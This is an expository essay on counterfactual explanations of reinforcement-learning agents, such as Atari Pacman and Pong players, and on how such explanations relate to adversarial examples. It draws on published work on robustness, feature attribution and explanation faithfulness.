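# Counterfactual explanations of agent behaviour: real reasons or adversarial examples?

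## What is a counterfactual explanation of an agent's action?

A counterfactual explanation of an agent's action describes a situation close to the one the agent was in, but in which the agent would have acted differently. Most of the agents in this literature play video games or drive simulated cars. They learned to do so by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself to collect more of them. The trained agent is usually a neural network with far too many parameters for anyone to tell from them why it turned left, for example. A counterfactual explanation shows how changing the network's input changes its action, without looking inside the network.

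*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the Atari game Ms Pacman, in which the player eats pills in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The agent does not take the fastest path to a pill in the top right corner. Perhaps it is avoiding a ghost, or perhaps it never learned the fastest path. In a second picture, which shows the same scene without the ghost, the agent goes right and takes the fastest path. The natural conclusion, which Huber and colleagues also draw, is that the agent was avoiding the ghost.

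That conclusion assumes that the two pictures differ only in the ghost. Usually a second neural network generates the altered picture, and such a network redraws the whole screen. Suppose it also darkened part of the wall too slightly to see. The missing ghost, the darker wall, or the two together could then have caused the turn to the right, and a viewer comparing the pictures could not tell which.

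### The search in symbols

A *state*, written s, is the information the agent acts on at one moment; for an Atari agent this means the last few screen images. An *action*, a, is one of the moves open to it, such as going left. The *policy* π is the learned rule that leads from the one to the other, so that π(s) = a, although, as Saulières (2026) notes in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, some policies give a probability for each action instead. A *counterfactual state* s′ is a changed version of s in which the policy should pick a different action a′, the *target action*. The standard problem is to find the closest such state:

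minimise d(s, s′) over all s′, subject to π(s′) = a′

Here, d measures how far apart two states are. In the Pacman case, s is the board with the ghost, a′ is "right", and s′ is the board without the ghost.

The recipe comes from outside reinforcement learning. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted something that a company could tell a person about an automated decision without laying open the algorithm. Their example is a loan applicant with an income of £30,000, who learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. To compute such statements they hold the trained model f fixed and look for the input x′ that makes

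λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

as small as possible. The first term grows as the model's output strays from the desired output y′, and the second as x′ strays from the original input x. The weight λ rises step by step until the output comes close enough to y′. Put a policy in the place of f and a target action in the place of y′, and the result is in essence the agent problem above.

Wachter and colleagues also point out a limit that carries over to agents. A counterfactual shows that the decision depends on the attributes it changes, but it is no evidence that the attributes it leaves alone were irrelevant. For example, we may learn something about ghosts from the Pacman picture without the ghost, but we can't learn from it whether the position of the other pills mattered too.

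Research on how people explain things to one another also supports the format's appeal. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews this research and concludes that people who ask why something happened are asking "Why P rather than Q?", even when they leave Q unspoken. P is the *fact* and Q the *foil*. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door shut, but not when it is turning on the air conditioning. Miller distinguishes the foil, which is a different outcome, from the counterfactual, which is a different cause. For the Pacman agent, the foil is going right and the counterfactual is the board without the ghost. The target action a′ is the foil, so it determines which question the explanation answers.

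### Measuring a counterfactual state

*Validity* is the share of counterfactual states that produce the target action when fed back to the agent. Huber and colleagues report a validity of 0.46 for an agent they trained to avoid ghosts, so about 46 of every 100 counterfactual states produced the target action.

*Proximity* and *sparsity* both describe how small the change is, but a change can score high on one and low on the other. Proximity is based on the total size of the changes, and sparsity on how many parts of the state changed. Huber and colleagues put both on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the picture is unchanged. Erasing one ghost scores high on both, but brightening the whole screen by one step out of 255 hardly affects proximity and reduces sparsity to zero.

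The pictures for the ghost-avoiding agent scored 0.995 on proximity and only 0.45 on sparsity. This means that 55 per cent of the colour values differed from the original, while the average change was about 1.3 steps out of 255. At least four in ten values therefore changed by fewer than ten steps, which is hard to see. Many of these faint changes may well be harmless, since the agent receives the picture in grey and at reduced size, but the two scores can't be used to tell which.

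*Realism*, which many papers call plausibility, means that a counterfactual state resembles states that occur in the environment. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) check this in a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme, using rules such as that no station may hold more bikes than its capacity. All the states from three methods that search by acting in the simulation passed, compared with 82 per cent of those from a version of GANterfactual-RL that they had adapted to numerical data. A search that only minimises distance does not enforce such rules. When Wachter and colleagues ran a plain version of their search on a model that predicts law students' grades, it produced values such as 0.3 and −1.0 for race, which the data record as 0 or 1.

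A state can be realistic even if the agent can't reach it. *Reachability* means that the agent could arrive at a state by acting. If one eaten pill were put back on the Pacman board, the state would be realistic, because another game could have left that pill uneaten, but no move could bring the pill back before the next level. In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) object that earlier methods can return states that have similar features but are far apart in execution. *RACCER* (2023) responds with a method that measures distance as the number of actions between two states and searches only states the agent can reach from its current one.

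*Faithfulness* is how well an explanation agrees with what the policy responds to. "The ghost kept it away" is unfaithful if darkening only the wall, with the ghost still in place, would have made the agent go right, no matter how many viewers find the explanation convincing. Saulières lists fidelity, the match with the model's decision process, separately from "persuasibility", the user's satisfaction, among the properties researchers use to evaluate explanations. None of the other measures guarantees faithfulness either. Validity comes closest, but it only confirms that the edit as a whole changed the action.

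The darkened wall resembles an *adversarial example*, which researchers on image classifiers have studied for years. This is an input that someone has altered so that a network's output changes although nothing that should matter has changed. Browne and Swift (2020) describe the typical case in *Semantics and explanation*, where no person can perceive the alteration and the network confidently misclassifies the image. The search for such an image is formally the same as the search for a counterfactual explanation. Wachter and colleagues had noticed this too, and suggested informally that adversarial images lie slightly outside the space of real images, usually called the *data manifold*. Almost none of the ways to colour a screen's pixels give a Pacman board. The few images that the game can produce make up the manifold, and all others are off-manifold.

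### Why agents are harder than classifiers

Unlike a classifier, which makes one decision about one input, an agent makes a sequence of decisions, and the reason for one of them may lie well before or after it. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of a small grid world in which an agent must pick up a key and open the lock of the same colour. The agent goes right because it picked up the blue key several steps earlier. In another example, a self-driving taxi takes a detour because it is on its way to collect a second passenger. Editing the present scene might flip either decision without revealing the earlier event or the current goal.

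Agents also lack a labelled dataset. A classifier's training images show what realistic inputs look like and which class people put them in. With an agent, researchers have to collect states by letting it play, and the only label on each state is the action the agent picked. The collection can be narrow because trained agents tend to repeat a few good routes. Huber and colleagues sampled 400,000 states for each of their agents; for the ghost-avoiding one, 40,580 remained after they removed duplicates and balanced the number of states per action. The policy under study therefore partly determines which states count as realistic.

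Agents also have no single "correct" action. If an invisible change to a handwritten 8 makes a classifier answer 9, anyone can see the mistake. Viewers can't check an agent's action this way, because a reward only indirectly specifies what to do, and quite different strategies can satisfy it. The Pacman agents of Huber and colleagues, for example, played very differently. One that learned from the game's ordinary rewards averaged 2,036 points and survived for 708 steps. The ghost-avoiding agent, which received a small reward for every step it stayed alive, averaged 944 points and survived for 6,490 steps. Facing the same ghost, the two might reasonably do opposite things. So when a tiny edit makes an agent choose a wrong action, a viewer may mistake the error for strategy.

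Lastly, the input often spans several moments. The Atari agents receive the current frame and the previous three, so they can detect motion. Huber and colleagues edit only the most recent frame, since that is what a person sees on the screen, and test the result by giving the agent four copies of it. Because the copies are identical, everything on the board appears to stand still. If the agent then changes course, the cause may be the missing ghost or the lack of motion. Giving the agent four copies of the unedited frame would help separate the two.

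### Changing the state or changing the action

Another kind of explanation, also called counterfactual, keeps the state the same and changes the action. Gajcin and colleagues give the example of a walking robot that justifies a left turn by showing that it would have fallen into a hole if it had kept straight on. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) does this systematically for an agent on a simulated highway. At a given moment, the method forces the agent to take its second-best action, lets the policy continue for a few steps, and shows the resulting path next to the one the agent actually took.

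Later work extends the idea over time. *TalkToAgent* (2025) lets the alternative action last for a whole interval, and *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) searches for altered action sequences that would have led to better outcomes. Counterfactuals about states and about actions both remain rare. In a survey of more than 250 papers up to 2024, Saulières counts five that compute counterfactual states and six that compare an agent's sequence of actions with an altered one.

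The two kinds are open to different mistakes. After a forced action, the simulator produces every later scene, so the policy never receives an altered input that could act as an adversarial example. But the viewer learns where an action leads, and Amitai and colleagues concede that their method does not explicitly answer the "why" question and leaves people to infer the agent's preferences from the outcomes. Changing the state gets closer to what the policy responds to, but it can show the policy something that may never occur in the game.

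The Pacman agent may have turned right because the ghost was gone or because of something else in the edited image. Both explanations fit the two images, but they predict different behaviour on other boards. If the agent was responding to the ghost, removing ghosts from other boards should also make it take the short path, and darkening the wall while leaving the ghost in place should not change its action.

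## How does a counterfactual explanation differ from an adversarial example?

Someone who wanted to explain the Pacman agent's detour would look for the closest screen on which it goes right. Someone who wanted to sabotage the agent could run the same search. Researchers have run searches of the second kind since 2014, mostly on image classifiers. They start from an input x and a network f, and look for the nearest input x′ that f assigns to a different class y′. Browne and Swift write this as a constrained minimisation, which looks like this next to the problem for agents:

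| | Minimise | Subject to |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual state | d(s, s′) | π(s′) = a′ |
| Adversarial example | d(x, x′) | f(x′) = y′ |

The rows differ only in their letters. Neither contains a term for whether a person could see the change or make sense of it.

Attackers often fix a limit ε on the size of the change and look for the most damaging change within it, rather than the smallest change that flips the action. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues did this with agents that play Atari games. For a choice between two actions, the two searches agree, since the smallest ε that flips the action is the distance to the nearest counterfactual state.

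### A linear example

A policy simple enough to solve by hand shows what such a search finds. Suppose the agent sees one grey image of 84 by 84 pixels, the size that Huang and colleagues used, so its input is 7,056 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, together with a constant b:

g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₀₅₆x₇₀₅₆ + b

The agent goes right if g is positive and left if g is negative. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. On the current screen g is −1, so the agent goes left. It would go right if g rose by slightly more than 1.

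One way is to spread the change evenly, brightening every pixel with a positive weight by ε and darkening every pixel with a negative weight by ε. Each pixel adds 0.01ε, and together they add 70.56ε. This total reaches 1 when ε is about 0.014, or 3.6 of the 255 grey levels, which is nearly invisible. Pixels that are already fully black or white can change in only one direction, but even if half of all the pixels couldn't change in the direction needed, the rest would need to change by only about 7 levels each.

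The change has to line up with the weights. If we brighten or darken each pixel at random by the same 3.6 levels, most of the effects cancel, and g typically moves by only 0.012. An agent can therefore cope well with ordinary noise and still switch actions after an equally faint change computed to make it switch. The more inputs the agent has, the fainter that change can be. With four frames instead of one, and weights of the same size, 0.9 grey levels per pixel is enough.

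The other way is to change as few pixels as possible. A single pixel can move by at most 1, which raises g by 0.01, so at least 100 pixels must change from black to white or from white to black. That is 1.4 per cent of the screen and easy to see. But the pixels need not be adjacent or form an object. Whether a pixel qualifies depends only on the sign of its weight and its current brightness, so a viewer would probably see scattered specks.

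The distance measure d determines whether the search returns the even change or the specks. Euclidean distance favours the even change, which has a length of 1.19, compared with 10 for the specks. Counting changed pixels favours the specks, which change 100 pixels, compared with 7,056 for the even change. The sum of the absolute changes is 100 in both cases, so that measure ranks them equally.

None of these measures favours removing a ghost. Adding or removing a ghost of 8 by 8 pixels could shift g by at most 0.64, which is too little to change the action on this screen. The search still returns a counterfactual state because it can combine pixels from anywhere on the screen.

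### When the two kinds of method coincide

Explainers and attackers use different algorithms, so the same problem on paper need not lead to the same answers in practice. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out how far apart the answers are. They assume that the model is linear near the input, f(x) = wᵀx + b, and they measure distance in the Euclidean way. The search that Wachter and colleagues proposed then minimises

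(f(x′) − s)² + μ‖x′ − x‖²

where s is the score to reach. The weight μ sits on the distance here, so letting μ shrink has the same effect as letting λ rise in the original formula. With m = s − f(x) for the gap between the target score and the present one, the best change is

δ = m w / (μ + ‖w‖²)

Pawelczyk and colleagues compare this with two well-known attacks. DeepFool steps straight to the boundary between two classes, with δ = −f(x) w / ‖w‖². Carlini and Wagner's attack gives δ = c w, where c depends on a number the attacker sets. All three changes lie along the same direction and differ only in length. As μ goes to zero, the explanation method gives the same change as DeepFool if s = 0, and the same change as Carlini and Wagner's attack if c = m/‖w‖².

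In the example above, m is 1 and ‖w‖² is 0.7056, so all three methods would return the nearly invisible change of 0.014 per pixel. If μ were 0.1 instead, the explanation method would change each pixel by 0.0124. That would raise g by only 0.88, so the agent would still go left.

For other settings, the paper gives an upper limit on the distance between the counterfactual x_CE and Carlini and Wagner's adversarial example x_AE:

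‖x_CE − x_AE‖ ≤ ‖(m/μ)(I − wwᵀ/(μ + ‖w‖²)) − cI‖ · ‖w‖

Here I is the identity matrix. For DeepFool, the term + (f(x)/‖w‖²)I replaces − cI. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that the bound is smaller when the score is already close to its target, and looser when the score changes steeply with the input. The bound is also loose when μ is small, because it grows without limit as μ goes to zero, while the actual distance shrinks to zero under the conditions above. The proof that the methods coincide therefore relies on the formulas for δ, not on this bound.

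A third comparison is between C-CHVAE, an explanation method, and an attack that looks for "natural" adversarial examples. Both search among the short codes from which a generative model produces realistic examples. If they use the same generative model and every feature is free to change, they solve the same problem. Their answers are then at most L(r₁ + r₂) apart, where r₁ and r₂ are the search radii at which the two methods succeed and L is an upper bound on how much the generative model can magnify a change in the code.

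Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the bounds on three datasets: census records of 48,842 people, used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, bail data on 10,000 defendants from COMPAS, and 1,000 German credit applications. They used logistic regressions and small neural networks, and the bounds held in every case.

They also ranked the features by how much each method changed them, and compared the rankings on the census and bail data. The gradient-based explanation method agreed closely with the two gradient-based attacks, with average rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.97. The average correlations were 0.90 to 1.00 for the two methods that search a generative model, but only 0.57 to 0.86 when an explanation method and an attack came from different families. In these data, an explanation resembled an attack most when both used the same type of search.

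These are all tables with few columns, and none of the models is a policy. The linear assumption is also strong for a deep network that takes screen images as input.

### Better distances and possible worlds

Wachter and colleagues conceded that an adversarial example is "a counterfactual by a different name", but they gave two reasons why adversarial examples, unlike counterfactual explanations, don't explain. Browne and Swift dispute both reasons.

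The first reason is that attackers use the wrong distance measures, which favour small changes to many variables. Wachter and colleagues prefer to divide each variable's absolute change by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the variable usually varies, and add up the results. This tends to concentrate the change in a few variables. Browne and Swift respond by citing Su and colleagues (2019), who found that for most images, changing a single pixel could make a network choose at least one wrong class. Such an attack visibly changes one pixel and nothing else, so a preference for few changes can't rule it out.

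This measure has a further problem on game screens. If a pixel has the same value in more than half of all states, its median absolute deviation is zero, and the measure treats any change to it as infinitely large. This would rightly stop the search from darkening a wall, but it would also stop the search from removing a ghost, because a ghost rarely covers any given spot in the maze.

The second reason is that adversarial images are not "possible worlds". *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2021) traces this idea to the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker. On their account, "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true if Q holds in the closest possible world in which S holds. Lewis added that a close world keeps the laws of nature and avoids widespread, varied violations of them, but can differ in particular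 facts and still be close. By that standard, a board without one ghost is surely closer to the actual board than a board with 7,056 slightly wrong pixels, but Euclidean distance between pixels can easily rank them the other way round.

Browne and Swift reply that manipulated images are part of our world. Other researchers have printed adversarial images and photographed them with poor cameras, and the images still fooled the networks. Browne and Swift's argument is strong for a self-driving car, and Huang and colleagues likewise suggest that paint on a road might confuse one. It is weaker for an Atari agent, because the game program draws every screen and never draws a wall 3.6 levels too dark, so such a screen is impossible in the game. Some generative models are designed to produce only possible screens, but a possible screen may also change the agent's action for a senseless reason. Limiting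 the search to possible screens would therefore not show that a counterfactual gives a real reason for the action.

### Do the changed quantities mean anything?

Browne and Swift argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are mathematically the same but differ in what the numbers stand for. Income, grades and body-mass index mean something to the person who receives the explanation, but the redness of one pixel doesn't, and the features people would consider relevant in an image are spread over many pixels. They therefore suggest explaining image classifiers in terms of a network's internal units. An image labelled "building" might have become "car" if the unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active. They call this example contrived, because in 2020 researchers could interpret only some units, and one unit responded to cats, foxes and cars alike.

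Freiesleben objects that attacks also occur where every variable has a plain meaning. Suppose a bank's model has learned that people with more pets tend to repay their loans, and an applicant falsely adds two pets to the form. The change is easy to understand, but the applicant has still tricked the model. Conversely, Freiesleben points to methods that produce apparently meaningful counterfactual images without using a network's internal concepts.

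Huang and colleagues found a similar case in the game of Pong. When they limited the sum of the changes to the screen, the best attack added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball and lost the point. The changed pixels mean nothing individually but together form an object from the game. The same picture would also work quite well as an explanation, because it suggests that the agent follows whatever looks like a ball. Likewise, the bank could learn from the pets that its model relies on them. Whether a change is meaningful and whether it tricks the model are therefore separate questions. Browne and Swift are right that an explanation has to use terms people understand, but an explanation that does so can still be an attack.

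Another proposal is to distinguish the two by purpose, since explainers want people to notice the change and attackers want to hide it. Freiesleben replies that a definition shouldn't depend on anyone's intentions. A loan applicant may want a counterfactual to deceive the bank, and an attacker may want a realistic image because it is harder to detect. Recent work further mixes the two purposes by using adversarial methods to build explanations. *ATEX-CF* (2026) uses an attack to choose which links to add to a network of connected items, and presents the result as a counterfactual explanation. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) still separates imperceptible noise from meaningful change, and says that attacks often produce such noise on "undefended" models. If so, the same attack may produce noise on one model and a meaningful change on another.

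### The true label

Freiesleben's own distinction starts from an imaginary classifier that is always right. If we search from a picture of a 3, we may find a similar picture of a 9, which the classifier correctly labels 9. That is a counterfactual. But no altered image can fool this classifier, so it has no adversarial examples, and the two can't simply be the same thing under different names. Freiesleben therefore defines them as follows:

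- A *counterfactual* to x is an input with a different output from x, at the smallest possible distance from x.
- An *adversarial* to x is an input with a different output from x, within a chosen distance ε, whose output is also wrong, meaning that it differs from the input's true label.

Freiesleben considers the difference in distance less important. An attack may change the input more than necessary, and attacks that do so often work better on other models. An explanation has to make the smallest possible change, because any superfluous change will look like a cause. For example, if the picture without the ghost also lacked a pill, a viewer might think that the pill mattered.

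The true label also helps to explain why the same search tends to produce counterfactual explanations for tables and adversarial examples for images. Realistic images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and those of different classes lie far apart. The nearest input with a different output is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data, and the network's output for such inputs is unreliable. Tables have fewer dimensions and simpler relations between their columns, so a small change is more likely to give a record that the model handles correctly. Freiesleben leaves open whether a better distance measure would yield fewer adversarial images.

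This is compatible with the results of Pawelczyk and colleagues. An explanation method and an attack may return the same altered loan application. Whether the application is adversarial depends on whether such an applicant would repay, which neither method checks.

In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by the size of the change rather than by the true label. While training a classifier, they search step by step for a counterfactual. The end point counts as a counterfactual once the model gives the target class a high enough probability. As an adversarial example, they use the last point in the search at which every feature has changed by less than ε. Training on both made their models more robust to attacks, so the rule is useful, but it would be a poor definition. A one-pixel attack would count as an explanation because it changes its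 pixel by far more than ε, and a point along the search may count as adversarial before the model's output has changed at all.

### Policies have no true label

Freiesleben restricts the definitions to supervised classification but adds that many of the notions extend easily to other kinds of learning. The true label is an exception. It often comes from human experts, and Freiesleben notes that an input without one cannot be adversarial. Nobody has labelled the Pacman screens "left" or "right", so the definition, taken literally, would mean that policies have no adversarial examples, even though Huang and colleagues found many.

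An obvious replacement is the optimal action, the one that leads to the most long-run reward. A counterfactual state would be adversarial if the agent's action in it were not optimal. We can compute the optimal action in a small grid world, but usually not in a game like Ms Pacman. Huang and colleagues instead assume that the agent plays well, so its preferred action on the original screen is optimal. Their attack then looks for a change that moves the agent away from that action. This makes sense for invisible changes, since the best action presumably stays the same.

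Asking whether the agent's new action is a mistake doesn't help to tell explanations from attacks. If the original action is still treated as correct, the agent makes a mistake when it moves right once the ghost is gone, and so does every other counterfactual that changes its action count as a mistake. If the action the agent prefers on the altered screen is treated as correct instead, the agent can never be wrong, so nothing is adversarial.

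Even if we knew the optimal action, the definition would misjudge two kinds of case. Suppose that left and right are equally good, and a faint pattern in the wall makes the agent switch from one to the other. The agent makes no mistake, so the altered screen is not adversarial by this standard, but the pattern is still a poor reason for the switch. Or suppose that an agent never learned that ghosts are harmless while they are blue, so adding a blue ghost makes it flee and miss some pills. That is a mistake, so the altered screen counts as adversarial, although it correctly shows that the agent avoids blue ghosts. For image classifiers, the label usually settles both whether the answer is wrong and whether anything relevant has changed, but for policies these are separate questions.

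We could also ask what a competent player would do on the altered screen. This works best where the rules leave little choice, such as at a red light. In Ms Pacman, competent players with different aims may respond differently to the same ghost, as Huber and colleagues' two agents might. An agent also chooses an action several times a second, and few players could say whether "left" was right at a given instant. They could more easily say whether two screens show the same situation, but that would not tell us whether the action was right.

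The third candidate uses this judgement to compare the agent with itself. A counterfactual state would be adversarial if the agent's action in it differed from what the agent usually does in equivalent states. An unusual strategy, such as always fleeing from blue ghosts, would not make a state adversarial, because the agent follows it consistently. This test also correctly classifies the counterfactual in the linear example as adversarial. The agent goes left on the original screen and on nearly every copy with random noise of 3.6 levels, so its turn to the right is an exception among screens that look the same.

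But someone has to decide which states are equivalent. We might call two Pacman screens equivalent if Pacman, the ghosts and the pills are in the same places. This rule ignores the life counter, so if the agent had learned to play more cautiously when the screen shows only one life left, an altered screen that correctly revealed the counter's role would count as adversarial. If we include the counter, we also have to decide whether to include the score, the colour of the maze and everything else on the screen. Deciding in advance which of these matter to the agent assumes part of what the explanation is meant to reveal. There may also be too few states to compare, because a trained agent that repeats the same routes may never have met an equivalent of the altered screen.

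## Can an adversarial counterfactual still tell the truth about a policy?

An altered screen can be adversarial and still be sound evidence about a policy. If darkening the wall makes the Pacman agent go right, then the agent would in fact have gone right had the wall been darker. What we can learn from this depends on why the policy responds to the wall and how often policies respond to changes like this. If they rarely did, we could treat an adversarial counterfactual as bad luck and run the search again.

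### How fragile are learned policies?

Huang and colleagues were the first to attack trained agents in this way. They trained agents on four Atari games with three learning algorithms, then altered each screen before the agent received it. In many cases, changing each pixel by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of one grey level, cut the agent's performance by half or more. Ordinary image files store only whole grey levels, so saving the altered screen would round the change away. Someone shown the original and altered screens as a counterfactual explanation would see no difference between them.

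Those attacks use the network's own weights, or those of a similar network, to compute the change. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) tests changes that require no knowledge of the network: shifting, rotating, blurring or brightening the screen, tilting its perspective, or adding compression artefacts. The paper reports the damage in five Atari games on a scale where 0 means no loss and 1 means the score falls to a fixed minimum. In BankHeist, rotating the screen by 1.4 degrees did damage of 0.997. In JamesBond, moving the picture by a single pixel did damage of 0.865, compared with 0.451 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. The simple changes did not always do more damage than the attack, but they usually did about as much. In 27 of 30 cases, they also left the screen closer to the original than the attack did, by a standard measure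 of visual similarity.

The usual remedy is adversarial training, which prepares an agent for the worst small changes to its input. Korkmaz compared two such methods with ordinary training in BankHeist and Pong and concluded that ordinary training gives more robust policies, though the evidence is more mixed than this suggests. Raising the brightness by anything from 3.1 to 20 made an adversarially trained policy collapse but hardly affected an ordinary one. At the settings from the five-game test, however, nearly all the policies collapsed regardless of training method. The clearest exception favoured adversarial training, as blurring the BankHeist screen caused damage of 0.983 to the ordinary policy and only 0.003 to one of the adversarially trained ones. It seems safer to conclude that adversarial training removes some weaknesses and adds others.

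More recent work has reduced the problem without solving it. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, tested four simulated robots that learn to walk, run or hop. Under the worst of six disturbances, policies from ordinary training lost at least 93 per cent of their return, which is the total reward they collect. Plain adversarial training made them sturdier, but cost 32 to 72 per cent of the return when nobody was attacking. BARPO, a method that uses a weaker adversary during training, largely avoided this cost, but its policies still lost 34 to 64 per cent under the worst attack. The results for the four-legged "Ant" show the pattern:

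| Training | No disturbance | Random noise | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,381 | 5,329 | −3,107 |
| Plain adversarial | 1,709 | 2,026 | 1,648 |
| BARPO | 5,024 | 4,979 | 2,825 |

The first row resembles the linear example, where random changes nearly cancel out but a computed change of the same size flips the action.

Fragility also depends on the task. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) attacked agents that receive only a few numbers instead of an image: 8 for landing a spacecraft and 25 for driving on a highway. One landing agent kept only 59 per cent of its normal score, averaged over attacks of different sizes, while no highway agent lost more than about 3 per cent under attack. Some defences ruined one highway agent's performance, but another scored the same under every attack and every defence. Perhaps it had learned a driving style that hardly depends on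 what other cars do. If so, it is robust because it mostly ignores its input, and a counterfactual explanation would have little to reveal.

As of 2026, an ordinary policy that acts on images probably has invisible counterfactuals close to most of its states, and a search for the smallest change will tend to find them. However, these studies measure how much reward an agent loses, not which pattern it responded to. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn a model of their environment, similarly criticizes earlier attacks for showing that agents are vulnerable but not which internal components are responsible.

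### The argument that adversarial counterfactuals are faithful

The policy does respond to an adversarial change, as anyone can confirm by feeding the altered screen back to the agent. If an explanation is faithful when it matches what the policy responds to, it seems arbitrary to reject one just because people find the pattern meaningless. Training rewards an agent for its score, not for using patterns that people can see.

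Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give this argument its best support, though for image classifiers. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is *useful* if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here, E is the average over the data. The feature is also *robust* if it still tends to agree with the label after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each input:

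E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A *non-robust feature*, in the sense that matters here, is useful but fails the second condition.

A feature can be reliable and yet easy to reverse. Suppose a fixed pattern of lighter and darker pixels runs through a set of 84 by 84 pixel photographs. In photographs of cats, each pixel deviates from its usual value by an average of half a grey level in the direction of the pattern, and in photographs of dogs by half a level in the opposite direction. If each pixel also varies at random by about 10 levels, nobody can see the pattern. But averaging these deviations over all 7,056 pixels shrinks the random variation to 10/84, or about 0.12 levels, so the average distinguishes cats from dogs almost without fail. An attacker can make a cat count as a dog by changing every pixel by one level against the pattern, which moves the average from +0.5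 to −0.5.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real networks use such features with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they picked a random target class, altered the image slightly until a trained network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. A picture of a dog might carry the label "cat" although it still looked like a dog. They then trained a new network on only these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

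If the alterations had been meaningless noise, the new network should have done no better than guessing, which gives 10 per cent. It got 63.3 per cent right, compared with 95.3 per cent for a network trained on the original data. The alterations might have slightly changed the visible features too, so a second version of the experiment always relabelled a given class in the same way, with all dogs becoming "cats", for instance. A network relying on visible features would then consistently give wrong answers, but the network trained on this data still got 43.7 per cent right. The invisible alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real cats.

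Ilyas and colleagues write that as long as models rely on non-robust features, explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Methods that make explanations look tidier hide part of what the model uses.

It is less clear how far this carries over to policies. The best evidence that it does is that attacks transfer between them. Huang and colleagues found that a change computed for one policy often harmed other policies for the same game, though less than the original, even when a different algorithm had trained them. Ilyas and colleagues explain such transfer between classifiers by arguing that separate networks learn the same useful patterns. But *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites earlier experiments in which policies shared adversarial directions across different games. A faint pattern that helps an agent play Pong has no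 obvious use in BankHeist, so some of these directions may come from how the networks process images rather than from anything useful in the games.

### The reply: one flip predicts very little

People usually want an explanation of an agent so that they can predict what it will do. "It was avoiding the ghost" helps them do this on thousands of boards that the agent will meet. "It would have gone right if these 7,056 pixels had been slightly different" applies to only one screen, which the game will never produce, so memorising the pixel changes wouldn't help a viewer predict the agent's next game.

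Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, accepts that the invisible features help networks to predict, but doubts that explanations based on them would give people any sense of understanding. Buckner also points out that a useful feature may be an artefact. For example, a lens flare in a photograph is a good sign of a bright light nearby, but the flare comes from the camera and is not part of the scene.

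I think the reply is right about a lone counterfactual, but it runs together two complaints.

One objection to adversarial counterfactuals is that the agent will never meet the altered screen, and another is that nobody can see what changed. But a policy may respond to a pattern too faint to see in every game it plays, and someone who measured that pattern with a computer could use it to help predict the agent. Whether an adversarial counterfactual reveals anything beyond its own screen therefore depends on what made the agent change its action.

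### Three possible causes of a flip

The policy may depend on something people can name, such as a ball-like shape in Pong. A screen with a fake second ball is off-manifold because the game never shows two, but anyone can check on other screens whether the agent follows whatever looks like a ball. If it does, the attack has revealed a decision factor.

The policy may also depend on something real that people can't see. Suppose that shrinking the Pacman screen to 84 by 84 pixels leaves a faint grey fringe beside each ghost, and that the fringe varies slightly with the ghost's direction. An agent could learn to use the fringe to predict where the ghost will go. Altering the fringe by two grey levels might then change the agent's action, and a viewer would see no reason for it. This counterfactual would faithfully explain how the agent plays ordinary games, but it would mean nothing to the viewer.

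Some dependences of this kind may be easier to interpret than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes non-robust features that are entangled with visible ones from those that respond to artefacts in the data and are unconnected to anything visible. The fringe is an entangled feature because it accompanies a ghost. A researcher who traced the fringe back to the ghost could restate the explanation as "the agent responds to the ghost's direction", but could not do the same for an artefact.

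Finally, the flip may be an accident of how the network behaves outside the states it was trained on. Suppose that 1,000 pixels along the border of the linear agent's screen are black, with a value of 0, in every state of the game. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to the value of its pixel, so these 1,000 weights keep their random initial values. If those values are 0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability, about 500 are positive. Brightening the corresponding 500 pixels by slightly more than 0.2 each, or 51 grey levels, raises g by slightly more than 1 and makes the agent go right. The counterfactual is valid, but it shows only which of the initial weights happened to be positive. A second agent trained on the same games from different random weights would probably not change its action.

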